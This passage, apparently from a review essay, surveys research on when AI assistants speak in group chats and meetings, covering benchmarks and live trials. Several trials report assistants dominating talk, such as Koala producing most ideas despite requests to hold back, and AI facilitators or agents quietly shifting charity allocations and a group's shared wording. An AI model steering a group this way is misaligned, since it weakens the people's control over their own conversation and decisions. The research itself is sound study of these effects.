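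PITCH cannot show whether an early message would steer the group, because the recorded chat continues as if nobody had posted it. It also cannot measure domination, because the model places each message only once, which doesn't show how often it would post on its own. It barely tests whether the model can leave a message out entirely, since members wanted that in only 44 of the 1,091 judgments.

### Models that miss their chances

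*When2Speak* tests silence much more thoroughly, though with invented conversations. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16,000 of them from scenarios based on the question-and-answer website Yahoo Answers, and was told to have an AI agent speak one to three times in each. At each point, the model being tested sees up to eight recent messages and outputs one symbol to speak or another to stay silent. In 86 per cent of the places where the agent speaks, nobody has addressed it, so the benchmark mostly tests self-selection.

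Results on the dataset include two error rates. The false interruption rate is the proportion of moments marked for silence at which the model speaks, and the missed intervention rate is the proportion of moments marked for speech at which it stays silent.

Most models given only a prompt spoke too much, although the prompt asked for restraint. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, spoke at 73 per cent of the moments marked for silence. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, cut this to 4 per cent, but the model then missed 52 per cent of the moments marked for speech. Other fine-tuned open models had similar results, speaking at 3.6 to 5.0 per cent of the moments marked for silence and missing 49 to 55 per cent of those marked for speech. They missed even more, 74 to 79 per cent, when they had to write the message instead of a symbol.

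The researchers then trained Llama again with reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions and penalises bad ones. The version that missed the fewest interventions still missed 19 per cent of them, and it interrupted at 23 per cent of the moments when it should have stayed silent.

These rates don't directly show how much a model would talk, because moments marked for silence are far more common. Only about 14 per cent of the moments in the dataset call for speech. If one such decision follows each human message, the earlier formula gives these message shares:

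| Llama 3.1 8B | Posts per 100 human messages | Of those, at moments marked for silence | Message share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 75 | 63 | 43% |
| Fine-tuned | 10 | 4 | 9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 31 | 20 | 24% |
| Speaking exactly as marked | 14 | 0 | 12% |

So the same model could produce between a tenth and two-fifths of the messages, depending on its training. Even the fine-tuned version, which has a low false interruption rate, would mistime more than a third of its posts.

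The mix of training examples seems to explain much of this. If most examples call for silence, a model can do well by nearly always staying silent, as the two smallest models in the study learned to do. For the reinforcement learning, the researchers used equal numbers of speaking and silent moments, because without that balance the model quickly stopped speaking altogether. A developer can therefore make an assistant more or less talkative by changing this mix, without teaching it anything about turn-taking. The "right" amount of talk in this dataset comes from an instruction to GPT-4 Turbo, and no group was the source of how often the agent should speak.

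In *Speak for Me*, Khan, Kirstein and colleagues (2026) found that a model without fine-tuning spoke too little when acting as a delegate, an assistant that speaks in a meeting on behalf of an absent person. They replayed 137 recorded meetings in which four people in assigned roles design a remote control, with the delegate standing in for one of them. For each point that person had made in the original meeting, they checked whether the delegate raised it within a few turns of a suitable opening. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, stayed silent in 51.4 per cent of cases when it worked from the transcript alone.

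The researchers then gave the delegate a running record of the meeting, which listed the current topic, open questions, each person's views, the points already covered and who had the floor. Silence fell to 2.5 per cent. In one case, the group wonders whether there are lights beneath the buttons. The delegate says nothing without the record, but with it suggests putting the lights around or inside the buttons, which is what the real designer said next.

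Once the delegate spoke more, it made the right point acceptably in 52 per cent of cases, up from 26, but it also spoke without doing so in 45 per cent, up from 22.5. Language models made most of these judgements. On a sample that people also checked, the models and people agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The choice of moments matters more than the judges. Khan and colleagues tested only parts of the meeting where the absent person had something to say, so complete silence always counted as a failure. A delegate that spoke at every pause would have had a silence rate of zero. The study shows that a model can miss good opportunities to speak, but it gives little idea of how much the improved delegate would say in the rest of the meeting.

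### Predicting who spoke next

Voice assistants often treat any pause as a chance to speak, which is reasonable with one user but disruptive in a meeting. Bhagtani, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Speak or Stay Silent*, took 120,160 decision points from workplace meetings, scripts of the sitcom *Friends*, and companies' earnings calls with investors. At each pause, the model plays one of the participants and chooses whether to speak. The correct answer is whatever that person did in the transcript.

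None of the eight prompted models did well. Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on the speaking moments and on the silent moments, so a model that always speaks scores 50 per cent. The best result was 64 per cent, and most of the open models scored close to 50. Most models spoke too often. On *Friends*, for example, Qwen3-8B always spoke when someone had addressed its character, but it stayed silent only 6 per cent of the time when its character was involved in the exchange and somebody else spoke next. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception in the meetings and earnings calls. It usually stayed silent when it should have, but missed most of the chances to speak when nobody had addressed its character directly. Fine-tuning improved the open models' scores by up to 23 points.

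Three people who tried 360 of the *Friends* examples scored only 60 to 66 per cent. They too did badly when a character was involved but didn't speak next, with 24 to 30 per cent correct. These people presumably know how to take turns, but an open turn has no single correct next speaker. If Joel and Priya both want to reply and Priya starts first, the transcript makes silence the right answer for Joel, although he had as much right to speak. In *Friends*, the scriptwriters also decided who spoke. Many of the apparent errors of judgment in this test may therefore be failures to guess who spoke first.

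### Group chats with generous labels

*GroupGPT* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used chats closer to that of the four friends. Thirty volunteers, with the other members' consent, supplied logs from nearly 50 real group chats on subjects from pets to programming. The researchers cut these into 2,500 segments to make the MUIR dataset. GPT-4o marked where an assistant should step in and why, and three people then corrected the labels on the 500 segments used for testing. The researchers preferred too many interventions to too few, because a later stage of the system could still hold a message back.

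By these labels, GPT-4o was right about when to post 58 per cent of the time, slightly below the 59 per cent for random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 74 per cent, a fine-tuned model with only 4 billion parameters reached 83 per cent, and three people working together reached 86 per cent. Shen and colleagues suggest that the large models were too conservative. But with such generous labels, a model can look too quiet just because it spoke less than the labellers wanted. Joel, who has already given up on one joke because of the assistant, might prefer the quieter model.

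GPT-4o scored low even though it produced the original labels. When it labelled a chat, it read a long stretch at once, including the messages after each possible intervention, whereas in the test it saw only the messages before. This hindsight probably helped with the labelling, as hindsight did in PITCH, but people's corrections to the labels may also explain some of the gap.

GroupGPT uses the small fine-tuned model to decide when to post and GPT-4o to write the message. GPT-4 rated 300 of GroupGPT's messages for relevance, coherence, fluency and helpfulness, and they averaged 4.7 out of 5, but it didn't rate their timing. Thirty users rated the timing 4.4 out of 5 with the small model and 3.1 without it. They rated only a handful of discussions on one topic, so the exact figures don't mean much, but a drop that large suggests that people notice when a prompted model decides when to post.

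### Telling models the rules

Bhagtani and colleagues' prompt told the models to speak when the last utterance addressed them and to stay silent when they were bystanders and the utterance was for someone else. The models still timed their turns poorly, and giving them the instructions twice changed the overall scores by only a few points. But the study didn't test the models without these rules, so they might have done even worse without them.

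Mori, Inoue and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Next Speaker Prediction in Multi-Party Conversation Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, made the comparison using recordings of three acquaintances talking in Japanese around a table, on questions such as what to take to a desert island. One of the researchers, who had trained in conversation analysis, marked whether the speaker had picked who would talk next in each of 1,000 turns, so that the actual next speaker would not be treated as the only right answer. The speaker had picked someone in 127 turns, and anyone was free to speak next in the other 873.

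GPT-5 and two smaller versions then had to name the next speaker, or answer that nobody could tell. In half of the tests, the prompt included a procedure based on the rules of Sacks and colleagues. Under this procedure, the model first had to work out whom the utterance was for and whether it called for a response. It was to name a next speaker only if the utterance was for a particular person and called for a response.

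Without the procedure, the models almost always named a next speaker and recognised only 2 per cent of the open turns. With it, they recognised 64 per cent. It reduced the models' tendency to settle on one likely person each time, which is not the same as favouring one participant throughout. The guesses were often sensible. In one exchange, a participant says "Ah, I see", which leaves the turn open, and GPT-5 names the person who hasn't yet given an opinion. Somebody else speaks next, but only to ask that person for their opinion.

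When a speaker had picked someone to speak next, the models detected this in 99 per cent of cases without the rules, but in only 76 per cent with them. Over the 1,000 turns, the models correctly identified about 540 more open turns with the rules, but missed about 29 more turns in which the speaker had picked someone. Larger models were better at identifying the person picked, but no better at detecting whether a turn was open.

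In a group chat, a model that treats every turn as belonging to a particular participant has little reason to speak unless it is that participant. Once it applies the rules, it recognises most turns as open to anyone, including itself. Mori and colleagues count this as an improvement, because a system that can't recognise openings can't join in. But stating the rules would probably make an assistant more talkative, unless its instructions also told it to leave most open turns alone. It may also answer for Sam if it mistakes Marta's question to him for an open one.

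Earlier work gave less reason to expect an effect. For *Large Language Models Know What To Say But Not When To Speak* (2024), Umair, Sarathy and de Ruiter played recorded speech to 118 people, who said "hmm" or "yes" wherever they felt a listener could respond. GPT-4o was poor at finding the same places from the words alone, and explaining turn-taking theory to it made no clear difference. *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue* (Inoue, Lala and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o was barely better than chance at working out whom a speaker was addressing in a three-person discussion task. Systems built for the purpose can do much better, and *Next Speaker Prediction for Multi-Speaker Dialogue with Large Language Models* (Hilgert and Niehues, 2025) reports one that matched people at predicting the next speaker.

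Software can also apply the rules, so that the model doesn't have to follow them itself. *Who Speaks Next?* (Nonomura and Mori, December 2024) did this with four AI agents discussing a murder in a role-playing game, each with its own secrets and aims. In one version, the agents could only select themselves. Each rated from 0 to 9 how important it was for it to speak, and the software gave the turn to the agent with the highest rating. This resembles rule 1b, except that importance rather than speed decides who speaks. In another version, a language model first checked whether the last speaker had picked someone to speak next, and if so, the software gave that agent the turn.

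With self-selection alone, one agent could take over. In Nonomura and Mori's example, a character named Kozue takes seven of the ten turns, five of them in a row, and asks questions without waiting for answers. When the software let the current speaker choose the next one, ignored questions and other breakdowns fell from between one and eight per ten turns to about one. This is weak evidence about groups of people, because GPT-4 counted the breakdowns, the researchers scored the players' progress by their own criteria, and no human took part in the discussions.

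In the printed examples, the added rule reduces Kozue's domination by making her wait for answers. She goes from seven turns in ten to five. But she still steers the discussion, because she takes every other turn and asks a question each time, so she mostly decides who will speak and what about.

Developers could add a similar mechanical limit to a group chat by blocking the assistant's posts until Sam has answered a question addressed to him. That would protect Sam's turn, but it would seldom apply in chats where anyone may answer most messages.

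### Why the results disagree

| Test | Conversations | Source of the right answers | Models' usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (PITCH) | Real typed chats | Members of the chat, afterwards | Prompted models post too early |
| *When2Speak* | Written by GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Prompted models mostly speak too much, fine-tuned ones too little |
| Khan and colleagues | Recorded meetings | What the absent person said | Prompted model stays silent |
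| Bhagtani and colleagues | Meetings, sitcom scripts, earnings calls | Whoever spoke next | Prompted models mostly speak too much |
| Shen and colleagues (MUIR) | Real group chats | GPT-4o, with corrections by three people | Prompted models post less than the labels require |

Prompted models also speak too readily in real meetings and post too early in real chats, so the invented conversations in *When2Speak* can't be the main reason they appear too talkative. The two tests in which prompted models seem too quiet both favour speaking. Khan and colleagues tested only moments when there was something to say, and MUIR's labellers leaned towards intervention. If a test includes plenty of moments when silence is right, most prompted models talk too much. Exceptions include Gemini 3.1 Pro in meetings and Qwen3-8B, which never spoke in *When2Speak* until the researchers fine-tuned it.

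The tests also differ widely in how often the model should speak. Speaking is correct at 49 per cent of the decision points that Bhagtani and colleagues collected, but at only 14 per cent of those in *When2Speak*, so a model that spoke 30 per cent of the time would do so too rarely for the first test and too often for the second. The gap is partly due to the model's different role in each. Bhagtani and colleagues have it imitate an ordinary participant, who may well take a quarter of the turns in a four-person meeting. Few groups would want that many turns from an assistant used to look up bus times.

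PITCH is the most relevant of the five to the friends' chat, because its groups typed, some of them were planning trips, and the members themselves judged the timing. Its main finding is about messages that come too early, but how much these matter depends on what people do next. In all five tests, the rest of the conversation stays the same whatever the model chooses. In a live chat, Priya may reply to a message that came ten turns too soon, and her reply gives the assistant a reason to post again.

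## Trials of assistants that speak unasked in live groups

People in a live group can answer an assistant, ignore it or tell it to be quiet, which isn't possible in the recorded chats in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Several research teams have put proactive assistants into live conversations to see how people respond. People complained when the assistants talked too much, and some asked them to stop, but the limits that worked were mostly ones the builders had put into the software.

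### An assistant that weighs its reasons to speak

Liu and colleagues started from a gap in the 1974 rules, which let anyone take an open turn but don't determine who will want it. They gave GPT-4o the last five messages from chats in the Multiparty Chat Corpus and asked it to name the next speaker. It was right 69.7 per cent of the time when the last message was for a particular person, but only 12.1 per cent of the time on open turns, slightly worse than guessing (12.7 per cent). Since 95 per cent of the messages in that corpus were open to anyone, an assistant that relied on such predictions would join in more or less at random. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 that could answer "anyone" instead of a name recognised 85.3 per cent of the open turns, so a model can learn to tell that a turn is open even when it can't predict who will take it.

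To find out why people take an open turn, the researchers had 24 people chat in groups of three, then go back through each chat and explain why they had spoken or held back. Participants mentioned relevance most often, 77 times. But 33 comments concerned balance, such as holding back to leave room for others or encouraging a quiet member to speak. The turn-taking rules don't call for balance, and these people were limiting their own share of the talk out of consideration for the others.

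The resulting system, Inner Thoughts, works in five stages. Suppose Marta writes that she would love to see the sea. Her message is the trigger, although ten seconds of silence could also be one. In the retrieval stage, the software searches the assistant's stored memories for related items, such as the price of cottages. In thought formation, the model drafts a few short thoughts. In evaluation, it rates each thought from 1 to 5 based on reasons for and against expressing it, which can include balance. In participation, the software posts the best thought if its score reaches a threshold. The threshold is higher if Marta's message was for Sam, but the assistant can still break rule 1a if it rates its thought highly enough.

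The score also grows by 2 per cent for every step the assistant has been silent. After ten silent steps, a thought rated 4 scores 4 × 1.02¹⁰, or 4.88. In two of the three versions that people tried, a score of 4.8 was enough for the assistant to answer in somebody else's place. A quiet assistant therefore becomes more likely to cut in even if its ideas are no better.

Six pairs of people chatted with the three versions for ten minutes each on Slack, a workplace messaging service, about hobbies, travel and weekends. When a version had nothing better to contribute on an open turn, it could post a quick reaction. The chance of this was 70 per cent for the "non-stop chatter", 20 per cent for the "active contributor" and zero for the "selective participant". The chatter had the strictest threshold for its more considered thoughts, so its talkativeness came from these quick reactions.

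Liu and colleagues don't report how many messages each version posted, but they asked participants how aware they were of the assistant. The median rating was 6 out of 7 for the chatter and 5.5 for the selective version. Six of the 12 participants liked the active contributor best, four the chatter and two the selective version, which seven people rated worst. Some found the chatter overwhelming, while one compared it to a group of friends who are excited to talk. Twelve people choosing among three versions at random would split at least as unevenly as six, four and two about 42 per cent of the time, so the trial is poor evidence for any particular level of talkativeness. But it shows that some people like an assistant that others strongly dislike, which makes it hard to choose one setting for a whole group.

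### Colleagues with three minutes to brainstorm

Two people chatting about their hobbies may welcome an AI assistant that joins in, but people with a task and a deadline were less tolerant of one in *Controlling AI Agent Participation in Group Conversations* (Houde, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025). Eighteen IBM employees, in six groups of three who already worked together, brainstormed on Slack for three minutes at a time on questions such as what to give away at a customer conference. Each group worked first without AI, then with a version of an assistant called Koala that they had to summon, and finally with a version that could speak unasked.

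After each human message, the proactive Koala drafted a reply, scored its value from 0 to 100, and posted it if the score was high enough. The model could not reliably tell whom a message was for, so the researchers added code that made Koala reply when someone named it and stay silent when someone named another participant. The code enforced part of rule 1a but left Koala free to speak on open turns.

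Koala produced 73 per cent of the ideas in the sessions it joined, and a third of the ideas the groups chose as their best. Houde and colleagues don't report its share of the messages or words. Thirteen of the 18 participants preferred the summoned version, and nobody preferred to work without Koala. But every group used the proactive version last, so some of the irritation may have come from tiredness or from being used to a quieter assistant.

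The participants' complaints were what one would expect given Koala's speed and the length of its messages. One participant found it hard to build on colleagues' ideas because everything moved so fast, and later recalled spending a lot of time "reading and not writing". At an average reading speed, a person can read about 700 words in three minutes, but only if they write nothing. Another participant said the group had "lost the race against the machines" because Koala's answers always came so quickly. A third compared Koala to "a pedantic student who wouldn't create space for others to participate".

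Koala also steered some groups without interrupting anyone. One participant said that their group had begun by asking Koala the question and then mostly narrowed down its list, which left less room for their own ideas. An assistant that speaks only when asked can have this effect just as easily. Nearly half the participants liked Koala's summaries, but about a third noticed mistakes in its answers or summaries, and one found that a summary included themes nobody had mentioned. Such a summary, like Priya's "So we're all up for the coast, then", attributes to the group something its members never agreed on.

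Counting ideas doesn't capture all of Koala's influence either. *Group Brainstorming with an AI Agent* (Muller, Houde and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of Koala brainstorms, found that ideas shaped by both a person and the AI were more likely to be among those the group judged best. If Priya improves on the assistant's suggestion, crediting only one of them with the result would be misleading.

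### Asking it to stop, and changing its settings

Some participants tried to quieten Koala in the chat. One wrote, "koala - leave the rest to us, ok?" Later in the session, the same person thanked it for its ideas and said the group would call on it if needed, which suggests that the first request hadn't been enough. Others suggested that it give people time to answer first, or ask before posting a list. But one participant asked the summoned version to help choose the group's best ideas.

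Nine months later, 14 of the 18 participants returned to try Koala II, which had a newer model and an instruction in its prompt not to dominate the conversation. They found it quieter, better timed and more relevant than the first version, though they were relying on their memory of a brief session. They made these comparisons before they saw any settings, so the improvement came from the researchers' changes and not from anything the groups had done.

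The researchers then showed them a settings panel that let anyone in the group switch Koala to answering only when called on, change the score a reply needed (50, 75 or 90), move replies into side threads, and shorten messages of more than 1,000 characters. Participants rated the controls 4.46 out of 5 for usefulness, but no group switched Koala to answering only when called on, although most of these participants had preferred that nine months earlier. One liked having Koala join in unasked because it prompted more engagement. A group may tolerate a proactive assistant more readily if it is quieter to begin with and members know they can restrain it.

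The controls also caused problems. One participant expected a high threshold to mean more messages, when it means fewer. Three groups moved Koala's replies into threads to reduce the distraction, but then had to keep checking the threads. A participant who changed the settings felt this had been intrusive towards a colleague, though the colleague didn't mind. Others proposed putting changes to a vote, or letting only an administrator make them in large channels. Participants also saw a drawback in instructing Koala through the chat, because everyone then has to read the instruction and the reply.

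### An agent with a target share

Developers can have the software count messages so that people don't have to complain when it posts too much. The agent in *Time to Talk* aims for an equal share of the messages. It played 21 games of Mafia with a total of 64 people. In Mafia, a few players secretly belong to the mafia, and everyone discusses whom to suspect and votes players out. The agent's model first decides whether to post. If it decides to post, a separate call to the same model writes the message.

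The counting kept the agent's posting rate close to a human player's, with an average of 4.28 messages per round of discussion compared with 4.54. The agent posted 211 of the 2,558 messages, or 8 per cent. But its messages averaged 10.7 words and people's averaged 4.2, even though the software capped each of the agent's messages at 25 tokens, the word fragments a model produces. If those averages hold across all the messages, the agent wrote about 19 per cent of the words.

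Mafia also lets players punish each other, and they tended to vote out whoever had posted the most. This looks like a penalty for talking too much, although players already under suspicion may post more to defend themselves. The players knew that one participant was an AI and identified it correctly 59.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 15 per cent for guessing among about seven other players. The study nonetheless describes this as a struggle to detect the agent. Players rated the AI's timing higher than its resemblance to a human, so they probably identified it by the content of its messages.

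### Letting people correct themselves first

The other assistants limit how often they speak, but people in conversation also hold back to let others correct their own mistakes. In *Jarvis*, Oh, Hiraki and colleagues (2026) built this preference for self-correction into a voice agent that joins Zoom meetings. The agent reads a document beforehand and speaks when the group gets a fact from it wrong or can't remember one.

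At each turn, the software calls a language model once to look for a problem that the document could settle and again to check whether the participants have already fixed it. By default, Jarvis can speak only after the software has detected the same problem twice and nobody has resolved it. Jarvis then waits for two seconds of silence, and it stops if someone talks over it for half a second. In another mode, it raises a virtual hand and speaks only once someone invites it to, so it gets its turn through current-selects-next rather than self-selection. If nobody invites it within a minute, it drops the point.

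Oh and colleagues first tested Jarvis on artificial conversations. With the delay and the check for corrections, it stayed silent in 97 per cent of cases where the speakers corrected their own mistakes. Without them, it stayed silent in 16 per cent and spoke before the correction in 80 per cent. Both versions used the same model, so the difference came from the software around it.

Twenty-three people then discussed research papers with Jarvis in 14 sessions, led by a member of the research team who made deliberate mistakes. Jarvis decided to intervene 164 times and spoke 134 times, about ten times per session. Oh and colleagues don't report what share of the talk this was. Of 223 errors and unanswered questions, Jarvis addressed 155, participants dealt with 19 first, and nobody resolved the other 49. People seldom used the time Jarvis gave them. This may be partly because many of the planted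 mistakes concerned details deep in the paper, but people may also have left the checking to Jarvis. There is no way to tell, because every session included the assistant.

Ten participants preferred that Jarvis raise its hand, five preferred that it speak directly, and eight said it depended. Nine interventions expired because nobody invited Jarvis to speak. The researcher leading the session gave permission, so the trial can't show how a group would share that job. *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (Houtti, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also found that people in video meetings preferred an agent that asked before intervening to one that acted entirely on its own. The same people explained away the agent's criticism of them, so permission to speak didn't give it much influence.

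Jarvis could influence a discussion without speaking. While its hand was up, its answer appeared on screen, and participants sometimes read it and stated the fact themselves. Someone counting turns would attribute the correction to those participants.

Fourteen participants thought Jarvis intervened about the right amount, five too much and four too little. It intervened 40 times when it spoke after detecting a problem once and 20 times when it needed three detections, but participants had no clear preference between the two settings. One participant found it "a little embarrassing" to be corrected "over and over". Jarvis gave people time to correct themselves, but when they didn't, it corrected them in front of the group, which people usually try to avoid doing to each other.

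### Scouting agents in forecasting teams

*Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026) reports both how much an assistant said and what the groups concluded. Three of the four authors work for Unanimous AI, whose chat platform and agents the study tested, and the fourth is at Carnegie Mellon University. The company markets such agents to organisations, in both summoned and proactive modes, so it has a commercial interest in good results.

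Baseball fans, recruited as paid participants through Prolific, discussed 34 upcoming games in five sessions of 24 to 32 people. They worked in groups of four or five and had four and a half minutes per forecast. For each forecast, half the groups had an agent that looked for gaps in the group's knowledge, searched the web and posted what it found. The agent weighed how urgent a message was against how much the group had said since the agent's last message.

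The agent posted 18 per cent of the messages, about as many per minute as a person. It didn't reduce how often people posted, which was 0.66 messages a minute with or without it. Those figures don't show whether people wrote shorter messages or talked to the agent instead of each other. An earlier study by some of the same researchers tested an agent that only answered questions, and group members contributed more evenly when it was present.

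Groups with the agent picked the winner in 42 of 55 forecasts (76 per cent), not counting ties, and groups without it in 33 of 55 (60 per cent). The difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). Groups with the agent also had 25 per cent less error on a more sensitive measure that included the margin of victory (p = 0.006). When groups predicted whether the total number of runs would be above or below the bookmakers' line, the agent made no significant difference. Schumann and colleagues suggest that people knew too little about such bets for the information to help. When they analysed both kinds of question together, the benefit for picking winners was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07).

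According to Schumann and colleagues, the agent supplied evidence and was not designed to sway groups with opinions. But if the agent made their forecasts more accurate, it must have changed some of them. In one discussion, a group leaned towards the Boston Red Sox until the agent reported that San Francisco's pitcher had been doing well. The group moved closer to San Francisco but still narrowly picked Boston, which won by two runs. The trial is some evidence that an assistant can steer a group, here apparently to the group's benefit, while posting no more than its members do.

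After the sessions, 82 per cent of survey responses described the agent's contributions as timely. Schumann and colleagues report no attempts to silence it. The survey used yes-or-no questions about whether the agents had been helpful, useful and timely, so it would have missed milder complaints like those from Koala's users.

### What small, short trials cannot show

| Trial | People | Time with the assistant | Assistant's share |
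|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 12, in pairs | 10 minutes per version | Not reported |
| Houde and colleagues | 18, in threes | 3 minutes per brainstorm | 73% of ideas |
| *Time to Talk* | 64, with 7 to 12 players per game | About 15 minutes per game | 8% of messages, about 19% of words |
| Oh and colleagues | 23, in twos and threes | About 50 minutes | Not reported |
| Schumann and colleagues | 24 to 32 per session, in fours and fives | 4.5 minutes per forecast | 18% of messages |

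None of these trials lasted long enough to show what people do once the novelty wears off. A user might enjoy the assistant for an evening and mute it after a month, or come to rely on it and stop looking things up themselves. Participants were also there to try the assistant, and many were paid, so they had reasons to tolerate it that friends in a chat don't have.

Whether group members already know each other also matters. The researchers recruited the baseball fans individually and reshuffled their groups during each session. Strangers like these risk little by disagreeing with each other or with the agent, but they have no shared habits for dealing with someone who talks too much. Koala's users knew each other, but they met in a channel set up for the study. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), a study of a personalised agent by its builder, reports that none of the earlier systems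 it reviewed had joined a group conversation with existing relationships. Marta may put up with the assistant for months because Sam added it, which a trial with strangers would not reveal.

Small trials can also miss serious but uncommon problems. If an assistant caused 19 per cent of the groups that used it to break up, a trial of 14 sessions would still have about a 5 per cent chance of including no break-ups.

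Researchers can tell whether an agent's influence helped a group forecast a baseball game by checking the forecast against the result. They can't check the friends' choice between mountain huts and a cottage on the coast this way, because it has no correct answer, though the friends do have to spend the weekend at the place they choose. For choices like that, experiments with AI facilitators measure how far the group's decision shifts.

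## Experiments on whether an assistant shifts what a group decides

Researchers measure how far an assistant shifts a group's decision by having many groups make the same choice and randomly assigning an AI participant to some of them. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, the AI changed what people said or decided while posting no more often than the people did.

### Dividing money between charities

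In November 2025, Parisi and colleagues had 879 people, in groups of three, divide $7,200 of real donations. In each of three rounds, members first divided a budget among three charities on their own, then discussed the choice by text for five minutes, then divided the budget again. The final divisions determined where the money went, and the researchers gave more weight to groups whose members agreed more closely, so everyone had a reason to compromise.

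The first experiment, with 204 people, compared three models, all given the same short instruction to help the group agree. In the second, with 675 people, each group had one round without a facilitator and two with Gemini 2.5 Flash as facilitator. Gemini summarised the discussion in one of those rounds, and in the other it followed a list of principles for dealing with common problems, such as members agreeing before anyone has given a reason. The table shows averages per discussion.

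| Facilitator | People's messages | People's words | Its messages | Its words | Its message share | Its word share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (second experiment) | 15.0 | 134 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Principles (second) | 14.0 | 132 | 3.9 | 120 | 22% | 48% |
| Summaries (second) | 14.0 | 128 | 4.3 | 186 | 23% | 59% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (first) | 12.4 | 122 | 2.0 | 226 | 14% | 65% |
| GPT-5 mini (first) | 10.9 | 100 | 5.1 | 579 | 32% | 85% |
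| Gemini 2.5 Flash (first) | 10.3 | 116 | 6.1 | 539 | 37% | 82% |

In the second experiment, both facilitators posted slightly less than an equal share of the messages (25 per cent with four participants) but wrote about half the words. In the first experiment, GPT-5 mini wrote so much that an average reader would have needed nearly two and a half of the five minutes to read it.

In the second experiment, the facilitators reduced people's participation only slightly. With a facilitator, people posted 14 messages between them instead of 15, and wrote two to six fewer words. People posted less in the first experiment, but every round had a facilitator, so there is no round without one for a fair comparison. In the second experiment, participation was also about as unequal with a facilitator as without one. The variance in people's turns was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarising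 one and 2.14 with the one that followed principles, each with a standard error of about 0.2.

On average, the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of the budget when the facilitator followed principles, and 3.8 points less when it summarised. Three charities shared each budget, so the average share was 33 per cent, and 5.5 points is about a sixth of that. The larger shift occurred with the facilitator that followed principles, which wrote the fewest words of the five.

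Facilitators didn't significantly increase consensus. After the first round's discussion, the median group already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement, so there was little room for it to rise. An organiser who measured only agreement would have concluded that the facilitators made no difference.

Parisi and colleagues planned in advance to test consensus and people's preferences. They describe their analyses of individual charities and of the conversations as exploratory, because they hadn't chosen the sample size with these in mind. With nine charities and two kinds of facilitator, there were 18 comparisons, enough that some differences could appear by chance. But both shifts had p-values below 0.001, and chance alone would produce even one result that strong in fewer than one in 50 such sets of comparisons. The effect is probably real, though a repeat that named the charity in advance would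 be more convincing.

The researchers also report that Gemini increased donations to an animal welfare charity in the first experiment. This evidence is weaker because that experiment had no rounds without a facilitator for comparison.

Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators changed the allocations by repeating members' proposals. If one member suggests giving the women's fund 10 per cent, well below what the others have in mind, and the facilitator's next message restates that figure, the group may treat it as the starting point. The shifts tended to be larger for charities on which people's allocations varied more, which fits this explanation. But repetition alone should raise a charity's share in some groups and lower it in others. To lower the average across groups, either members would have to propose low figures more often than high ones, or the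 facilitator would have to repeat the low ones more often.

Participants generally preferred having a facilitator. In explaining why, they mentioned inclusion in about 200 comments, saying for example that the facilitator "made sure everyone was heard". But in their ratings of each round, they felt no more heard with a facilitator (4.4 out of 5) than without one (4.5). Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion. The term may be slightly harsh, because a facilitator can give a quiet member's point more weight by repeating it, even if that person posts no more often, though if this happened, it didn't show in the ratings.

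In the first experiment, people liked Gemini and GPT-5 mini better than Claude 4.5 Haiku, although each wrote more than twice as much as Haiku. A developer who relied on users' preferences would therefore have had little reason to make the facilitator write less.

### A game with exactly equal turns

In the charity discussions, the facilitators happened to send close to an equal share of the messages. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made turns exactly equal by design. Groups of 24 players described the same tangram, an abstract figure made of flat geometric pieces, over 40 rounds. In each round, the software paired players at random, and each player wrote one sentence about the figure without seeing what their partner was writing. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning, and they earned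 more for higher scores.

Nobody could post twice, answer first or interrupt. The players knew that a partner might be an AI agent, but not how many agents there were. Chen and colleagues measured consensus as the average similarity between all the players' final descriptions.

| Agents among the 24 players | Final consensus | Change from the all-human group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.695 | |
| 3 (12.5%) | 0.751 | +8% |
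| 8 (33.3%) | 0.534 | −23% |
| 12 (50%) | 0.594 | −15% |
| 18 (75%) | 0.725 | +4% |

The results fell into three patterns, depending on the number of agents. With three agents, the group agreed more closely than people did by themselves, mostly on descriptions of the kind people prefer, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit". The agents seemed to adapt more than the people did, although three agents are too few to be sure. With eight or 12 agents, neither side fully adapted to the other, and agreement fell. With 18, agreement recovered because people had moved towards the agents, and the group settled on words such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical".

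The agents had a disproportionate influence on the wording even when they were well short of a majority. In groups where a third of the players were agents, Chen and colleagues put the agents' contribution to the final shared vocabulary at 60.7 per cent, on a scale adjusted for the numbers of people and agents so that 50 per cent means equal contributions per player. To calculate this, the researchers took each word that lasted through the final five rounds and counted who had used it during its first three rounds. A score of 60.7 per cent means that each agent contributed about one and a half times as much as each person. If every word had that score, the agents would account for about 44 per cent of the early uses, although they had only 33 per cent of the turns.

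Chen and colleagues attribute this to the agents' descriptions, which were alike from the start because the same model wrote them all, and which changed less from round to round than people's did. A person who met several agents therefore kept reading much the same sentence, while the other people each had their own idea of what the figure looked like. Each player had an equal share of the turns, but because one model played all the agents, it wrote a third of all the sentences.

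The researchers then kept the number of agents at eight but changed their instructions. In one version, they told each agent to persist with its own wording. Consensus fell by a further 9.6 per cent, but the agents gained more control over the ideas in the descriptions. Chen and colleagues measure this control as the ratio of the agents' contribution to the ideas to their contribution to the vocabulary, which rose from 0.60 to 1.30.

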